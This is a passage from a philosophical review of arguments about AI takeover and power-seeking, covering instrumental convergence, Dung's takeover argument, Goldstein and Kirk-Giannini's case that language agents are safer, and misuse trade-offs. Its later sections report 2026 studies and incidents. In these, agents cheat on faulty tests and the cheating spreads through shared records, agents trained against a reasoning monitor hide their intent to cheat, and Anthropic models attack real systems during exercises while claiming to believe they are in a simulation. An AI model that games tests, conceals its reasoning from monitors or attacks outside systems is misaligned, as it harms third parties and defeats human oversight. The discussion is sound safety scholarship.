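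The reply to Müller and Cannon assumes that a rational agent protects its goals. But Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, a machine free to change its goals won't necessarily improve them.

### From misalignment to an attempted takeover (P4)

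Most of the philosophical criticism concerns P4. Dung starts from instrumental convergence and adds that a system optimising for a final goal will pursue any means it believes it can achieve if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, as measured by that goal. Taking control would end human interference and free up enormous resources, and for a sufficiently capable system the drawbacks might be small. Dung observes that humans reduced the number of gorillas without setting out to, because they wanted the land.

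Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises this reasoning and names Dung among those who use it. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claims that many agents will seek power and that many will seek it even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third claim is strong enough to support the argument. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but would have no reason to conquer them.

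Dung uses a cost-benefit argument to try to establish the third claim, but it works only if the system counts harm to humans as a small cost. In *Instrumental Divergence*, which criticizes Bostrom, Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want. Assuming that costs are low therefore means assuming something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality doesn't justify.

On the forum, Dung came close to conceding the point. He found a takeover plausible for a unified, sufficiently powerful agent that cares nothing for human freedom or welfare, but said the outcome is hard to predict if either the unity or the "full misalignment" is missing. This is a serious problem for the calculation, because a reader who counts any mismatch as misalignment for P3 but assumes total indifference to people for P4 will get too high a probability.

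Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme indifference. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because the replayed attack of July 2026 showed that what a model says about morality is a poor guide to what it does. Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when asked about harm, but it went on attacking, though the incident was nowhere near an attempt to disempower humanity.

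Even an AI that wants power might prefer to bargain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Barnett thinks states hold back more because of what they would lose in a war than because they care about others. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that humans and an AI might disagree about who would win, and that humans couldn't know whether a stronger AI would keep its promises. Dung's definition of "capable" doesn't settle whether an AI would bargain, because it guarantees that an attempt to take power would succeed but doesn't specify how much the AI would lose in the process.

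Bales adds that an AI has most reason to control people when it is strong enough to do so but still needs their labour or could be threatened by their resistance. A much stronger system might ignore them. It could still ruin them by taking the resources they live on, but probably only if its goals were nearly insatiable.

### Messy minds and the reward function

Dung takes most seriously the objection that AGI might have a messy mind like a human's, with many competing drives, any of which might deter it from seeking world domination. He replies that an unpredictable mind is no more likely to be friendly, and that current methods seem to produce minds with less conflict among their drives. In reinforcement learning, the reward function appears to set the system's final goal, and the system learns to seek other things only as means to that goal.

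The claim that reward fixes an AI's final goal conflicts with Dung's defence of P3, where he cites goal misgeneralization as a reason to expect misalignment. The program that hoarded keys had been rewarded for opening chests. If the reward function had fixed its final goal, it would have had no reason to collect more keys than it needed to open them. Dung can't rely on both claims in general. If reward does fix the goal, his second difficulty for designers largely disappears. If it doesn't, he needs another reason to expect an AI to have coherent goals.

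Barnett also argued that reinforcement learning selects models that score well and doesn't write a goal into them. Dung agreed that it need not produce a clean set of goals but thought that it often does, as when a program single-mindedly exploits a game score. He added that rewarding many different things might have a messier result. The hoarding program gives his view some support, since it shows that an agent can pursue the wrong goal single-mindedly. But both examples are simple game-playing programs. Hägele and colleagues found that large models' errors on hard tasks become less consistent as the models reason for longer, which is evidence against Dung's view in those cases.

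### What an agent with random goals would do

Supporters of instrumental convergence have also tried to prove it. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) shows that, in a certain kind of model, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Shutdown is a dead end in such a model, so most agents avoid it. Thorstad replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep for ever but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. If that seems silly because the sheep-counting states are so alike, then counting states is not a good guide to what an agent would do in the original model either.

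Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of two actions, but with three or more, some are more likely to be preferred than others. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the spread of action A's expected value is proportional to √ΣP_A(W)², where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to outcome W. The square root is 1 for an action with a certain outcome and 0.5 for one that leads to four outcomes with equal probability. The certain action is therefore more likely to be the best option available, and also the worst.

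Gallow finds three such biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards having more choices later. The third is not a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can choose safety, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. All else being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to choose the roulette. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

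Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that they will against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, and cites Dung among those whose worries depend on power-seeking. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer power when one option clearly offers more of it, but often neither option does. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out and leave the rest equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will choose the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because it gives a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9.

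Absolute power is different because an agent that can bring about any outcome will choose its favourite, and no gamble can be worth more to it than that. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. This helps Dung's argument, because P4 concerns systems that would succeed if they tried to take control. But Tarsney makes exceptions where seeking power has serious drawbacks or the agent already expects to do well without it, and he thinks the result has little predictive value in a world of many rivals where none can hope for such control. He also gives no reason to think that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

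## Whether language agents make catastrophe less likely

Arguments about agents with random goals matter less if developers can tell an AI system what to aim for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents make this possible. They accept that training a neural network to maximise a reward often produces the wrong goal. They propose stating the goal in English to a system that already understands English.

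### How a language agent works

Their main example is a 2023 experiment in which Park and colleagues populated a simulated town, Smallville, with language agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. A program records what the agent observes around town as sentences in a file called the memory stream. The file soon grows unwieldy, so the program uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to score the memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones. The model also draws general conclusions from them, a step called reflection, and the program adds these to the file. Each day the model writes a plan based on the agent's goals and the selected memories. The agent acts on the plan, and the model revises it if something unexpected happens. One character, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it canvassing, and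 by evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

In a language agent, the language model does most of the reasoning, and the surrounding program adds the memory and long-term planning that the model lacks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such a system could in principle become AGI, by which they mean a capable long-term planner with a wide range of goals. It would need better ways of acting on the world, more memory and a model that reasons better.

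### Goals in plain English

The paper claims three gains in safety, and the first concerns reward misspecification. Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised the underside without stacking anything. A language agent would instead be told to put the red brick on the blue one, and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

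Written goals should also reduce goal misgeneralization. The agent that hoarded keys had learned to value them because collecting keys had reliably led to rewards for opening chests. A language agent given the goal of opening chests and told that keys open them would see that spare keys are useless. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to choose the gem, because nothing in its training had separated colour from shape. A designer can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters.

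The remaining gain is interpretability, or how well people can understand why a system acts as it does. Anyone can read a language agent's stored goals and plans. Its neural network is opaque, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that human brains are too, and we still explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

All this depends on the model following the written goal as its author meant it, and developers train the model with the same methods whose faults the paper describes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to help with harmless requests but which also explained how to steal without getting caught. A written goal removes the need to design a reward for stacking bricks, but someone still has to train a model that reliably follows written instructions. That may be the easier problem, since one model can be used for many tasks.

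Unfamiliar situations also pose a problem. Suppose a language agent is mining the seabed, out of contact with its overseers, and finds an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. The paper concedes that the agent might dangerously keep mining, but replies that a human might too.

### The revised probabilities

To estimate the effect on risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from four probabilities in Carlsmith's 2021 analysis, each conditional on someone having built AGI and on the earlier steps in the table having happened. They expect language agents to make the first and third steps "very substantially" less likely and the second "moderately" less likely. They try two readings of these phrases. In one, "very substantially" means a tenfold reduction and "moderately" means a reduction by half. In the other, the reductions are by half and by a quarter, respectively.

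| Step | Carlsmith | Larger reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI with an acceptably low chance of seeking power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI without it | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI meets inputs that cause it to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
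| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

The larger reductions cut the risk by a factor of about 200 and the smaller ones by a factor of about 5. The paper's headline claim is a cut of roughly one order of magnitude, which lies between the two results but follows from neither. None of these factors comes from data. The calculation shows how much the risk would fall if the reductions were of these sizes.

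The argument also depends heavily on whether developers adopt language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect them to, because language agents plan better than rival designs, are easier to use, and appeal to governments and customers who want systems they can understand. They also expect the safety benefits to attract investment. They say their revised probabilities already allow for the chance that developers won't adopt language agents.

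The lowest figure, 0.05 percent, requires near certainty that other designs will not decide the outcome, as an example that is not in their paper shows. If there is a 20 percent chance that other designs decide the outcome and keep the original 10 percent risk, those cases alone contribute 2 percent. The total then stays near 2 percent even if language agents reduce the risk to 0.05 percent in all other cases. For the total to be 0.05 percent, the chance that other designs decide the outcome could be no more than half a percent, even if language agents posed no risk. Multiplying the reductions obscures this requirement, because all the reductions disappear together if developers choose another design.

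The paper gives some reason to doubt that language agents will be adopted almost universally. They may struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, it says, which would encourage investment in reinforcement learning. One suggested remedy is to add modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow tasks, but these could bring back the problem of specifying a reward. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the contest version on a forum, a reader also asked what would happen as the world changed and the language model lacked the concepts to reason about it. The reader thought that waiting for people to develop new ideas and then retraining the model would be too slow to compete.

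### Whether the model could have its own agenda

A more basic worry is that an advanced language model might develop goals of its own. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it could write a plan that secretly served those goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model isn't told that its answers drive an agent and doesn't know how the agent works, so it has no reason to mislead and can't tell which answers would steer the agent. Running the agent also doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so the model would have to write any long-term scheme into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

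As further safeguards, they suggest that developers could keep GPT-4 as the reasoning model and improve the agent's memory and tools instead, or have GPT-4 grade how dangerous a stronger model's plans are. Developers could also let the agent act only when, say, ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

A forum commenter objected that developers would train models specifically to act as agents. Feedback on long tasks would in effect teach a model that it was running an agent, and it might also learn this directly from its prompt or memory. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model like GPT-4 receives prompts from huge numbers of users and forgets each one. To manipulate an agent, it would have to work out that some prompts came from that agent, devise a plan, and store the plan where it could find it again but people could not. He added that a model trained to act as an agent and then left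 to operate in the world is not a language agent in the paper's sense, and that the claim was only that some ways of building agents are safer. The commenter accepted this but doubted that developers would adopt those ways.

### What agents did in 2026

The commenter was right about how companies would train and use models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, alternating between written reasoning and actions, so they plainly had information showing that their outputs controlled an agent. Anthropic also trains its models by reinforcement learning in many task environments, and reports that reward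 hacking in those environments gets harder to reduce as models advance.

The assumption about fixed weights has held up better, but fixed weights don't guarantee stable behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. The experiment is relevant to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's suggestion that developers can constrain agents with written rules such as "Do not harm humans".

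Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent broke it after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule were the same throughout. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A written rule can therefore be enough to prevent cheating in one model but not in another, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason.

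The experiments also show a problem with relying on overseers to catch bad plans by reading them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. The readable record made cheating easy to detect, but it also helped cheating spread. A warning in the team chat worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but 82 percent of agents still cheated if it came afterwards.

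Written notes passed on the habit less strongly. When a fresh agent received only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated on a new problem 39 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent without that history. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The cheating isn't power-seeking, so these agents could still count as fully aligned in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's sense. But the results are evidence against the claim that written instructions effectively remove the problem of reward misspecification.

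### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Reading an agent's plans is useful only if they reflect what drives its behaviour. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes followed a hint in the prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer, and then justified the answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that language agents would not receive biased prompts. They also reported trying similar prompts on GPT-4 without reproducing the effect.

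The first reply underestimates how much ordinary work can influence agents. In Vaid's team experiment, the record that swayed the agents came from other agents doing their tasks. Many agents wrote that they copied an earlier cheat because it had been accepted. But Vaid relies more on experiments that changed the label on the cheat, because written reasoning can leave out the real causes of behaviour. He also describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading an agent's reasoning. When the researchers trained agents heavily with a reward that included the monitor's verdict, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning.

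Anthropic's first account of its incidents relied too much on the models' written reasoning. In July 2026 it said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system.

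This is a problem for the comparison with human beliefs and desires. In a language agent, a stored belief is supposed to guide action, so changing the belief should change what the agent does. Mythos 5's statements about a simulation seem to have worked more like excuses. They also misled one monitor, but newer monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

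The incidents give little reason to fear that the models have a secret agenda. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models behaved harmfully about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that training on more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning, so the fault may be correctable.

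A defender of the 2023 paper could say that these systems aren't language agents of the Smallville kind, since developers trained the underlying models to act. That would protect the claim about safety but undermine the prediction about adoption. If leading companies now build agents differently, the chance that other designs determine the outcome is well above half a percent, which is too high for the 0.05 percent figure to hold. If the systems do count as language agents, the evidence bears directly on the paper's claims about written goals and readable beliefs.

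Goldstein's later work is also less hopeful about alignment. In a reply to critics of their paper on AI survival, Cappelen and colleagues, including Goldstein, say they raised several challenges to the idea that humanity will survive by aligning very powerful AI, one being that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Svarc writes in *Defending Alignment* that their analysis covers the next few thousand years. The 2023 paper, by contrast, discusses AGI that might arrive by 2070. The two positions are compatible, because language agents could be safer than other designs and still not safe enough. But anyone who expects AI goals to conflict with ours should hesitate to assign only a 4 percent chance to safe AGI being much harder to build.

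### Easier alignment and malicious users

In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, Yum (2024) argues that language agents may not make the world safer even if they are easy to align. Yum grants Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, and adds that they must then also make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions. This second claim is hard to deny, because nothing in the method distinguishes good instructions from bad ones.

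The final premise is that people will therefore be more likely to build harmful systems, and that this probably makes language agents do more harm than good. Yum supports the first claim by pointing out that armies, repressive governments and criminals all have reasons to want such systems. Readable plans might also encourage them, since a group afraid of an unpredictable AI might go ahead if it could check the system's reasoning. Even a mistaken belief that alignment had become easy could encourage them.

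Yum admits that the case for the second claim is more speculative. Some harms, such as extinction caused by an engineered weapon, are irreversible, while no benefit guarantees lasting safety. Malicious users can also skip the testing and regulation that slow useful products, and causing harm is generally easier than sustaining a benefit. Yum doubts that restricting access would solve the problem, because software leaks and people who seem responsible may not be. Training models to refuse harmful requests is not enough either, since users keep finding ways around the refusals.

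Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a reply in the same journal, agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that reducing one risk may increase the other. But he objects to how Yum adds up the consequences. He argues that an alignment strategy should be judged by how much it changes the likelihood and value of each outcome, compared with a baseline such as AI research continuing at its normal pace without the strategy. Yum lists good and bad outcomes of well-aligned AI, from better cancer detection to mass surveillance, but most of these depend on advances that will probably happen anyway.

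Yum's table also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, the outcome that language agents are supposed to prevent. Yum does say that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when translation software garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear catastrophe are worried about advanced agents that competently pursue unintended goals, not about simple programs making mistakes.

He is right about the comparison, but this doesn't show that language agents are beneficial overall. The smaller reductions in the 2023 paper lower the risk of a misalignment catastrophe by about 8 percentage points. If both kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, easier alignment would outweigh this gain only if it added more than about 8 points to the risk of catastrophic misuse. For a reader who thinks the original misalignment risk was only 1 percent, less than 1 extra point would be enough. Neither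 philosopher estimates how much the risk of misuse would increase. The two effects also depend differently on how widely language agents are adopted, because preventing a loss of control requires nearly every powerful system to be safe, while a single malicious user might cause a disaster.

Dung, who is more pessimistic, later reached a similar view of the trade-off. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that alignment doesn't by definition increase the risk of misuse, because the effect depends on whose goals the system serves. An AGI aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would leave out no one whose interests it could sacrifice. But they think the trade-off is likely in practice, because many alignment techniques give whoever controls the system fine control over its behaviour. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests,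 but someone with enough access can easily remove the refusals with further training.

They also distinguish an AI whose goals match its users' present wishes from one that keeps following those wishes as they change. The second kind is less likely to drift out of control but easier to misuse. A language agent whose goal is a sentence in a file seems to be the second kind, because anyone who can edit the file could change its goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about a system aligned well enough to carry out instructions but not well enough to resist harmful ones.

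Some measures might avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs without making the system easier to redirect. They have more confidence in governance. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release and clarifying who is liable for harm could each reduce one danger without obviously increasing the other.
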